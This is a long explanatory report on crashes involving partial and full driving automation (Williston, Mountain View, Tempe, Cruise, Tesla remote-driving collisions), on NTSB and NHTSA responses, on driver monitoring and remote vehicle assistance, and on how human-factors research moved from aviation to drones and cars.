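The driver seems to have learned how long he could ignore the warnings. Tesla's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and to use automatic steering only on highways with entry and exit ramps. The car enforced neither rule. Above 45 mph, it waited between one and five minutes before the first warning, and it let him use Autopilot on a two-lane road with no central divider.

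The Board gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It said Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for so long and use the system in ways the manufacturer warned against.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had already closed its own inquiry into the crash without finding a defect. It also reported that crashes severe enough to set off an airbag had become about 40 per cent less frequent after Tesla installed automatic steering. A consultancy, Quality Control Systems, later obtained the data and found that most of the cars had incomplete mileage records and that the crash rate had risen among the rest. Neither result is strong evidence about the effect of Autopilot, because both compared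 crash rates before and after installation, whether or not drivers were using the system.

### Mountain View: a car that steered into a barrier

In March 2018 a Tesla Model X was heading south on a motorway in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. Where an exit ramp split off to the left, the car steered out of its lane into the paved triangle between the ramp and the main road. It was no longer following another vehicle, so it accelerated from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph, and the driver died. The barrier's crash cushion would probably have saved him, but an earlier crash had flattened it and the state had not repaired it.

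The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) attributed the steering error to the system's limitations. The driver did not respond, probably because he was playing a game on his phone, and the Board again blamed overreliance and Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring. Autopilot had detected his hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds, though not in the last six, so by that measure he had been fairly engaged until just before the crash.

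At Williston, the driver had to notice that the car was failing to react to something in plain view. At Mountain View, the automation created the danger, and the driver had about six seconds to react after the steering error began. A driver watching the road could correct the error in that time, but one who first had to look up from a phone would have little time left. The Mountain View driver had told his family that the car had veered towards the same barrier on earlier trips, so knowing about the fault did not keep him watching for it.

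The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) describes another fatal crash, in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. A Tesla on Autopilot hit a semitrailer, almost three years after the Williston crash.

### Tempe: the last six seconds

Customers were supervising the cars in the Williston and Mountain View crashes. In Tempe, Arizona, the supervisor was a safety driver, whom Uber had trained for at least three weeks and paid to watch the road. On the night of 18 March 2018, she was on her second lap of a test route in a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was walking a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

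The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct what followed. In the table, lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | The operator looks down towards her phone |
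| 5.6 | Vehicle, by radar | She is about 350 feet ahead. The car is doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, by lidar | The software predicts that she will stay still, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | It predicts that she will stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | It predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | The prediction alternates too |
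| 2.6 | Bicycle | It predicts that she will stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | It predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | She is partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | She is in the car's path and it is too late to steer round her. The software holds back emergency braking for one second |
| About 1 | Bicycle | The operator looks up |
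| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator steers left, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict her path because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement, although she had been crossing the road the whole time. Uber had also not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, even though the company trained its operators to watch for them.

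Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they made the software wait one second in an emergency to check the hazard or let the operator act. The software did not alert the operator when this wait began. If braking within the system's limit of 7 m/s² could still prevent the crash after the wait, the car would brake that hard. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

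At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was doing 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. The braking needed to stop in time was

speed / (2 × time left) = 19.3 / (2 × 1.2) = 8.0 m/s²

This was only slightly over the limit, and the police measured braking of 9.0 m/s² from the same car on that road. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the speed at impact to roughly 15 mph. But Uber's engineers, who had left almost all of the emergency response to the operator, had also limited how fast the braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

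She could have prevented the crash. When the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 243 feet (74 metres) from Herzberg and needed about 21 metres to stop. That left 53 metres, or 2.7 seconds, for an attentive operator to start braking. The Board estimated 1.9 seconds by a more cautious method. Both times are longer than the 1.14 seconds that test drivers took on average in manufacturers' reports.

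The operator's personal phone had been streaming a television show since before the car left the garage. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the phone, and one look lasted 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators recorded unusual events, but the tablet's records showed no such activity.

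### Safeguards that Uber had removed

Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre got broadly similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

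Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe a system on F-16 fighters that takes over only when the pilot is about to hit the ground, and credit it with saving 13 pilots since 2014. Like Volvo's emergency braking, it leaves the person in control until a crash is imminent. Uber had reversed these roles, so a person had about a second to take over from the machine and prevent a crash.

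Uber had also removed a second person from its test cars. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried an operator behind the wheel and a colleague who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to the operator so that it could put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors, still used two people in each car. A colleague in the next seat would probably have objected to the television show.

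### The Board's use of "complacency"

The NTSB called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", citing experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, studies of aviation crashes and air traffic control, and NASA's definition of complacency. It concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, much as Fitts and his colleagues had told engineers in 1951.

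Research on complacency explains some of what happened. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, thought those 73 trips explained why she felt able to look away. He also described Uber's managers as complacent, who had dropped the second crew member when everything seemed to be going well.

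The people in the laboratory missed failures while doing other tasks experimenters had given them, but the Tempe operator chose a forbidden task before the trip began. Reliable automation can explain why that felt safe, but not why she broke the rule. The Board also cited Moray and Inagaki, who asked how often a sensible operator would check. The answer is easy in this case, since she had to watch the road and had no good reason to look at a television show.

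Uber's records are better evidence that the problem went beyond one person. Its managers rarely reviewed the footage of operators, and usually only after somebody reported an offence. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, and they retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The records don't show how many operators regular checks would have caught.

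The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It said Uber contributed through weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's light supervision of testing as contributing factors.

### What the Board asked for

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to restrict partial automation to the conditions it was designed for, and to find better ways of sensing whether the driver was engaged. For speeds above 45 mph, Tesla shortened the time before the first warning to two or three minutes. It also made automatic steering unavailable for up to an hour after a driver ignored three sets of warnings. But drivers could still use automatic steering on any road with adequate lane markings. By the NTSB's February 2020 hearing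 on the Mountain View crash, the other five companies had replied formally and Tesla had not.

After the Mountain View crash, the Board asked NHTSA to develop standards for driver monitoring that would account for foreseeable misuse and prevent complacency, a concept from cockpit research. Once the standards were ready, NHTSA was to require monitoring systems that met them in cars with partial automation.

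For test cars, the Board wanted NHTSA to require safety reports from developers and to evaluate those reports. The reports were voluntary, and by late 2019 only 16 companies had submitted one, although 62 held test permits in California alone. The Board also asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators. NHTSA did not make the safety reports mandatory, but in 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or partial automation.

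Uber made more changes than the Board asked for. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. If the operator looked away for several seconds, a camera system now sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor.

### Watching the hands or watching the eyes

Carmakers first monitored drivers through the steering wheel. A sensor measures torque, the turning force on the wheel, which the weight of a resting hand can produce. The sensor is cheap, but it can't detect whether a driver holding the wheel is watching the road or reading a phone. It can also miss a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it. Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. About half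 of the 3,858 warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Over the weeks, warnings became less likely to escalate as drivers learned to respond in time. That is useful if they also looked at the road, but the driver in the Williston crash had also responded to his warnings.

The sensor is also easy to fool. On a closed track in 2021, *Consumer Reports* hung a weighted chain on a Tesla's steering wheel, and the car drove with nobody in the driver's seat.

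The alternative is a camera that tracks the driver's head or eyes, often with infrared light so that it works at night. Cadillac's Super Cruise used one from 2017. The American Automobile Association compared both methods on the road and reported in 2022 that cameras alerted distracted drivers about 50 seconds sooner on average. The test covered only four cars, and drivers who tried could defeat either kind of system for a time.

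The European Union requires a distraction warning in every new car, a rule that covered only new models until July 2026. Above 50 km/h, the car must warn a driver who looks down for more than about 3.5 seconds. The Tempe operator looked down six seconds before impact, so this warning would have sounded with about 2.5 seconds left, roughly the time she would have needed to stop. The warning would not help drivers who, like those on the Volvo track, already have their eyes on the obstacle.

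A camera also matters less than how the carmaker uses it. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated 14 partial automation systems on their safeguards, including monitoring, warnings and limits on use. It rated 11 poor and only one acceptable.

### The Autopilot recall

In 2021 NHTSA opened a new inquiry after several Teslas on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* had described an early case in Culver City, California, in which a Tesla hit an unoccupied fire truck at about 31 mph.

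In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, though it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. A software update made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver turned on automatic steering away from motorways, and suspended drivers from using the feature if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. The Board had asked in 2017 for automatic steering to be confined to the roads it was designed for, but the update did not do this.

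NHTSA published its findings in April 2024. Out of 956 reported crashes, it identified 467 that fitted one of three patterns:

| Pattern | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left the road where tyres had little grip | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off automatic steering | 111 |

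The first pattern is the same as in the Williston crash. In the third, as in the autopilot failure over the Everglades in 1972, the person wrongly thought the machine was still in control. These counts show how crashes happen when supervision fails, but not whether Autopilot makes driving more or less dangerous, because they don't include the miles driven without a crash.

On the same day, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Updated cars had kept crashing, and NHTSA's tests had raised concerns. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. In January 2026 Tesla stopped making automatic steering standard on new cars in the United States and Canada, and offered it through a more capable package called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The change was as much commercial as safety-related, and drivers using the new package still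 have to watch the road.

### What juries decided

Tesla won the first two jury trials over Autopilot crashes, both in California in 2023, after arguing that the drivers were responsible. It settled the family's lawsuit over the Mountain View crash in 2024.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided against Tesla over a 2019 crash at Key Largo. A driver using Autopilot had dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend were standing beside it; she was killed and he was badly injured. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla argued that no car of that time could have prevented the crash. The families' lawyers argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot run on that road and had led drivers to trust it too much.

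The jury found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The trial judge upheld the award in February 2026, and Tesla had said it would appeal. The jury did not accept that a driver's obvious fault excuses the manufacturer, though one verdict does not settle the law.

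### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had described the opposite outcome, in which the person nearest to the machine takes all the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compared the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that when people hold an operator responsible who had only limited control over the system, the operator absorbs the legal and moral damage, which protects the company and the technology's reputation.

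Elish drew on two main accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control-room light showed that the system had ordered a valve to close, not that the valve had closed, and the operators got much of the blame. After Air France 447, public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, although the automation had left them with little practice at high altitude and then failed in a confusing way. Airbus and Air France were convicted 17 years after the crash, which moved legal responsibility to the companies, subject to appeal.

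In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the Tempe crash. In 2020 the state charged the car's operator with negligent homicide. Managers, not the operator, had chosen to switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, delay the system's emergency response and remove the second operator from the car, and they faced no charges. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

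The Tempe crash differs from the Air France crash in what the humans were doing. The Air France pilots were trying to control their aircraft and misunderstood it. The Tempe operator could have stopped the car with the brake pedal at any time, the driving system gave her no misleading signal, and watching the road was her main duty. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to a television show and was checking work messages on a company phone, but even by that account she was not watching the road.

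There is a good case for holding safety operators responsible for crashes like the one that killed Elaine Herzberg. Herzberg had not agreed to take part in a test, and the operator was the only person in a position to protect her at that moment. A company can't prevent every lapse through design, and if the law excused operators whenever automation made them inattentive, the most careless would benefit most. Blaming the operator also need not reduce the company's responsibility. Deterrence is a weaker argument. Google's employees looked away although they knew cameras were filming them, and making airline pilots accountable in an experiment did not significantly reduce their errors. Punishing one operator is unlikely to make the next one watch the road for hours, but a second crew member or a gaze alarm might.

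The operator's conviction was defensible, but Elish's argument applies to the decision to prosecute only her. A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage, as the Miami jury did, while a criminal court decides each defendant's guilt separately. It can judge whether a company's decisions were criminal only if a prosecutor brings charges over them.

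## Remote staff for driverless cars, from 2020

When Waymo opened its driverless taxi service near Phoenix to the public in 2020, a car that got stuck could get help only from people in a distant office. These people work much as drone crews do. They see the road through cameras and reply over a data link, and each serves many vehicles, several of which may need help at once. Unlike the safety driver in the Tempe crash, they haven't been in the car on its way to the problem, so they have to work out the scene from scratch.

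The companies published few details of this work until February 2026, when Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent questions to seven of them. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* sets out his findings. The companies' letters show two designs.

### Advice or control

All seven companies employ people who advise the vehicles, but only Tesla said that its staff may also drive them. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the staff who support Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers, and said they can't steer or brake a truck. In Waymo's letter Ryan McNamara, its head of operations, described remote assistance roughly as follows:

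1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as a blocked lane, and sends a request. It may do this even when it could safely go on alone.
2. Software passes the request to a free agent who has qualified for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path.
4. Meanwhile the car goes on controlling itself, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the problem before the agent answers.
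5. If advice does arrive, the car checks it against current conditions and follows or rejects it. The agent then waits for a request from another car.

The whole exchange takes seconds on average. Agents don't watch the cars between requests.

Tesla's staff also wait for a request from the car or its passenger. They can advise the car, change its path, or order it to move a short distance forwards or backwards. If all of that fails, an operator can drive the car directly, according to Tesla's letter. The operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, after the connection has been checked, and can't exceed 10 mph.

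| | Remote assistance (Waymo) | Remote driving (Tesla's last resort) |
|---|---|---|
| Who steers and brakes | The car | The operator |
| If the picture arrives late | The advice may be out of date, but the car can reject it | The operator steers by an old picture |
| If the link fails | The car drives on and finds a place to pull over | The car loses its driver and has to stop by itself |
| Likely mistake | Telling the car something false | Hitting something close by |

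Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving, which lets an agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, agents had used it only in training.

Remote assistance assigns monitoring to the machine and judgement to the person, which is close to what Fitts and his colleagues recommended in 1951. But it works only if the car can detect that it needs help.

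### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The car moved without an order from a remote worker. Cruise employed people who could have looked at the cameras and seen that something was badly wrong, but it did not require their approval before a car moved after a crash. Cruise then recalled its cars and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a collision like this one.

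California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and accused the company of misrepresenting its cars' safety. Cruise later admitted sending federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging.

The scrutiny also revealed how much the cars relied on staff. The New York Times reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied that cars received remote help for 2 to 4 per cent of the time, and the company said it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. An assistant with 15 cars that each need help 2 per cent of the time is busy for 30 per cent of a shift. With 20 cars at 4 per cent, the assistant is busy for 80 per cent. Operators in earlier studies had begun to do worse at about 70 per cent.

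Other companies also treat pulling over as the safe response to trouble. McNamara wrote that Waymo's cars alert an agent within about a tenth of a second of a collision, but pull over whether or not the agent confirms it. Pulling over without waiting makes sense if the car is blocking traffic and the link to the agent is slow. But the Cruise accident showed that the car also needs a reliable way to check that nobody is trapped underneath, which McNamara did not describe.

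### Forty-three cars for each person on duty

Waymo declined to give Markey its ratio of staff to vehicles, calling it confidential. But McNamara said that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. That makes roughly 43 cars per agent, though some will be parked or charging. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described the agents as "overseeing" the fleet, which wrongly suggests that they watch the cars constantly.

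None of the seven companies would say how often its staff step in. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests would be misleading because the cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Waymo also withheld the share that led a person to change the car's plan, which Markey had asked for. Motional gave no total, but said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026.

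Waymo's other figures do put a ceiling on the help its cars receive. Seventy agents working around the clock supply 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week, and the cars make about 400,000 paid trips in that time:

most help possible per trip = 11,760 × 3,600 / 400,000 ≈ 106 seconds

The cars drive about ten miles for every paid trip, including the distance without passengers, so remote agents can't be secretly driving them most of the way. The maximum time agents could spend helping per trip would allow one long intervention or a dozen short ones, so it doesn't show how often they help. The actual time must be lower because agents are not busy every second.

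Averages also don't show what happens when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo later said that its cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation, and that a spike in requests had caused a backlog and added to the congestion. If 300 cars send requests at once and each takes an agent 20 seconds, 70 agents need about 86 seconds to clear them, and by then some cars will have reached another dead light. Adding staff helps, but a company would have to pay for people who are idle on ordinary days.

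### Delay, and what an agent can know in a few seconds

Markey's office collected these figures for the time a signal takes to travel one way:

| Company | Usual delay | Worst case, where given |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from the Philippines | |
| Nuro | 200 | |
| Motional | 300 from car to staff, 80 back | |
| Zoox | | 333 |
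| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Markey's staff warned that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They cited a 2019 simulator study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, in which 28 people drove worse at about that delay. According to the crossover model that engineers use for pilots, a remote driver with ordinary reactions and a 300-millisecond round-trip delay would have to make corrections about half as strong as those of someone in the car to stay equally stable.

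The comparison is much less useful for remote assistance, which six of the seven companies say they provide. An agent who takes several seconds to read the scene and reply adds far more delay than the network does. The car also controls its own speed and steering throughout, so late advice matters mainly if the scene has changed and the car hasn't detected it.

The agent's understanding of the scene is probably a bigger limit than the network. In a 2017 experiment, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a monitor, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and judge their speeds. People placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. An agent who replies within a few seconds may therefore know roughly where things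 are but not how fast they are moving. The clips showed a motorway-style road from the driver's seat, whereas agents are trained, have several camera views, and often help a car that has already stopped. Stationary scenes are easier to judge, which is a good reason for a car to stop before it requests help.

Companies treat the work as tiring even though staff don't watch the cars constantly. May Mobility gives its staff a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks. Waymo judges its agents partly on how quickly they handle requests, and also measures whether they were correct. Pressure for speed is a risk because the car has often proposed an answer and the agent only has to agree.

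### When the advice is wrong

Each company assured Markey that its cars would refuse unsafe advice. His office contrasted these assurances with an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on wrong information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

A car can reject a remote agent's suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. It has much less basis for rejecting an answer about what something means, such as whether a bus is loading children, because it requested help when it could not determine this itself. The car's check on the agent is therefore strong for obstacles and weak for rules and signals. There is also a danger that the agent answers quickly, expecting the car to catch mistakes, while the car proceeds because the agent has confirmed that it may.

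Markey's staff asked whether the agent in the school bus case held a US driving licence. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold local licences, although Waymo trains them in US road rules and keeps its most complex cases for a US team. A licence test is a crude check, but local knowledge matters most when agents are asked what a sign or signal means.

### Five Tesla collisions

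By autumn 2026 Tesla had reported five robotaxi collisions to NHTSA that happened after a remote operator took control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, a summary of reporting by the news site Electrek.

| Date | Place | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | The car would not move forward. The operator accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
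| January 2026 | Austin | The operator took over to help with navigation, and the car hit a construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | The car hit a tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | The operator drove between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and hit the SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | The operator drove between a utility pole and a dumpster, and hit the dumpster | 1 mph |

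Delay may have contributed to the two faster collisions. Tesla has not published its delays, but if the link adds 0.3 seconds and the operator needs one second to react, a car at 9 mph travels more than 5 metres before it responds. At 0.4 mph it travels only about 23 centimetres. An operator creeping past a parked SUV had time to stop if they could see the gap closing, so a poor view of the car's corners is a likelier explanation for the slowest cases.

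The first two collisions happened even though a safety monitor was in the car both times, with no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

These cases were also hard to find. The remote operator's part in the first two became public only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its descriptions of crashes. The Houston collision was the first that Tesla coded as having a remote operator, according to Electrek (2026). Markey had asked every company to report any crash in which remote staff played a part. Tesla did not answer that question in its reply of 26 March, although two of the five cases had already happened.

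Five collisions don't give a collision rate, because Tesla doesn't publish the number of times its operators take control. Five would be alarming in 50 takeovers but not in 50,000. Even with that number, comparing remote operators directly with the automation would be unfair, since they take over in difficult situations that the automation has already failed to handle.

### The California freeway ban

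On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing all traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV cited repeated incursions into construction zones, including some in May that Waymo had supposedly corrected. Waymo said that the November construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

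Neither the DMV nor Waymo has publicly said that remote staff played a part in these events. The cars may have failed to recognise the closures and so not requested help. Waymo's recall in June supports this explanation, because it concerned software that had missed ramp closures and construction zones. Another recall, on 20 November, covered closed freeway lanes and junctions where someone directs traffic by hand, according to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*. Alternatively, an agent may have seen a car's request and approved the wrong route, as in the school bus case. Waymo records every exchange between agents and cars, so it could settle the question by releasing the records for those two days.

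If the cars sent no requests for help, more remote agents or a faster link would have made no difference. A safety driver would have seen the cones. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel.

### Rules for people who aren't in the car

California has regulated remote staff since it first allowed driverless testing in 2018. A company must keep a communication link to the car and train its remote operators. Nuro told Markey that the DMV reviews its California staff and adds them to the company's permits. Since July 2026, companies have also had to run a phone line for emergency services and direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of an official order.

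The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators when nobody in the car can take over. The operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027. In separate advice in 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended that the government prohibit remote driving from abroad.

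German law separates remote supervision from remote driving. The 2021 act on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", who can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes or switch the car off, but doesn't have to watch it continuously. This is close to Waymo's arrangement. Since December 2025 a separate ordinance has allowed trials of remote driving in approved areas, and Tesla's use of remote driving as a last resort would probably need permission under rules of that kind.

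UN Regulation 157 covers cars with a driver in the seat, so it doesn't deal with remote staff. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving more generally, which requires manufacturers to present a documented argument that the system is safe. A manufacturer whose cars depend on remote staff would have to include those staff in the argument.

The United States has no federal standard for remote staff. Senator Edward J. Markey's office promised a bill covering where they work, how much signal delay is allowed, what qualifications they need and what companies must report. Reporting deserves priority, because a limit on delay for remote assistance would be largely guesswork until companies disclose how often their staff step in, how long requests wait for an answer, and how often that answer is wrong.

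## How people, money and ideas moved between the fields

Waymo, Aurora and Nuro, which all answered Markey's questions, had founders or early leaders who had built robots for driving contests run by the Pentagon. The psychologists who studied automated cockpits came to work on drones and cars by other routes. Careers, funding and citations give some evidence of how much the drone and driverless-car fields drew on aviation research.

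### Researchers who changed fields

Mary "Missy" Cummings has worked in all three fields. She was a US Navy pilot from 1988 to 1999 and flew A-4 and F/A-18 jets. In Studio 360's *Making Friends with Drones* (2013), she estimated that about two dozen of her friends had died in crashes, which she blamed on poor design or on pilots misunderstanding what a system was doing. She completed a doctorate in systems engineering in 2004. According to AIAA (2016), the American society of aerospace engineers, she built a laboratory at MIT to study how people operate drones, and later moved it to Duke University.

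At Duke, Missy Cummings also studied driverless vehicles, and in 2017 she joined a federal committee on automated transport, according to Duke University's *Engineering, Automation, Military*. From late 2021 to January 2023 she advised NHTSA on safety. In Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer*, she recalled the uncoordinated alarms that bombarded an Airbus crew after an engine failure in 2010, and warned that extra information in a car distracts drivers from the road. Her effect on regulation is hard to trace, because NHTSA had already opened its Autopilot inquiry and ordered companies to report crashes before she arrived.

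Several other researchers worked on more than one kind of vehicle:

| Researcher | Aircraft | Drones and other robots | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duane McRuer | Models of piloting, 1967 | – | Models of driving, 1977 |
| Raja Parasuraman | Experiments for a US Navy cockpit programme, 1992 | Teams of simulated robots, 2005 | – |
| Michael Barnes | The same Navy programme, 1992 | Unmanned vehicles for the US Army, 2006 | – |
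| Mica Endsley | Situation awareness in pilots, 1988 | Chief scientist of the US Air Force, 2013 to 2015 | Study of driving a Tesla, 2017 |
| Stephen Casner | Airline pilots' skills, 2014 | – | Partly automated driving, 2016 |
| Neville Stanton | Airliners with one pilot, 2015 | – | Drive-by-wire, 1996 |

*Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) cites McRuer's models, which show that engineers were using similar control equations for pilots and drivers long before cars steered themselves.

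Parasuraman and Barnes took part in a Navy programme on adaptive automation called Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits. Parasuraman recalled that Barnes was a key figure in developing the programme and later applied adaptive automation to unmanned vehicles. Parasuraman dated the programme to 1980 but also placed it after papers published between 1985 and 1988, so it probably began later. In 1999 Christopher Miller described an assistant that let Apache helicopter pilots negotiate with a computer over who did what. He too later moved to drones, helping to develop the playbook interface.

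Endsley's Tesla study covered six months of her own driving, so its only subject was an unusually well-informed driver. Stanton moved from cars to airliners, the opposite direction from most of the other researchers.

The most direct transfer to cars probably ran through Germany. In 2003 Frank Flemisch and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center suggested that a pilot could handle an automated aircraft as a rider handles a horse, with loose reins when the horse can find its own way and tight reins when it can't. Flemisch then moved to the German Aerospace Center, where he worked on applying it to cars. He also belonged to Tom Gasser's group, which drew up categories that SAE's levels of driving automation closely followed.

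People who changed fields are easy to find because they published in both. Their careers show that some researchers moved from aviation to drones and cars, but not what share of drone and car researchers did.

Ideas also moved towards the cockpit. Thomas Sheridan had developed supervisory control for mechanical arms and submersibles. In 1981 he served on a committee that reviewed NASA's research on pilots, alongside Stanley Roscoe and the manager in charge of integrating the flight decks of the Boeing 757 and 767. The committee's report, *Aircrew-Vehicle System Interaction* (National Research Council, 1982), described the human operator as increasingly a supervisor of computers that control the machine. The 767 entered airline service the same year.

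### Who paid for the research

NASA's Ames Research Center began studying how pilots control aircraft in the 1950s, and NASA started its programme on human factors in aviation safety in 1973. The committee found that NASA and the armed services coordinated their work about as well as was practical, and that the FAA relied on both for much of the research it needed. But it thought NASA's projects lacked a central question. It also warned that there was no organised data or tested method for predicting how automation would affect pilots. It advised NASA to work out general principles and leave specific design guidelines to manufacturers.

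This advice probably made the results easier to use in other fields, because a general principle about monitoring, unlike a guideline for the 767's mode panel, can apply to a car.

The Office of Naval Research paid for Sheridan and Verplank's undersea study, and the Navy paid for the cockpit programme that Barnes helped to develop. In both cases the military funded general research on how to divide work between people and computers, which researchers then applied to other machines.

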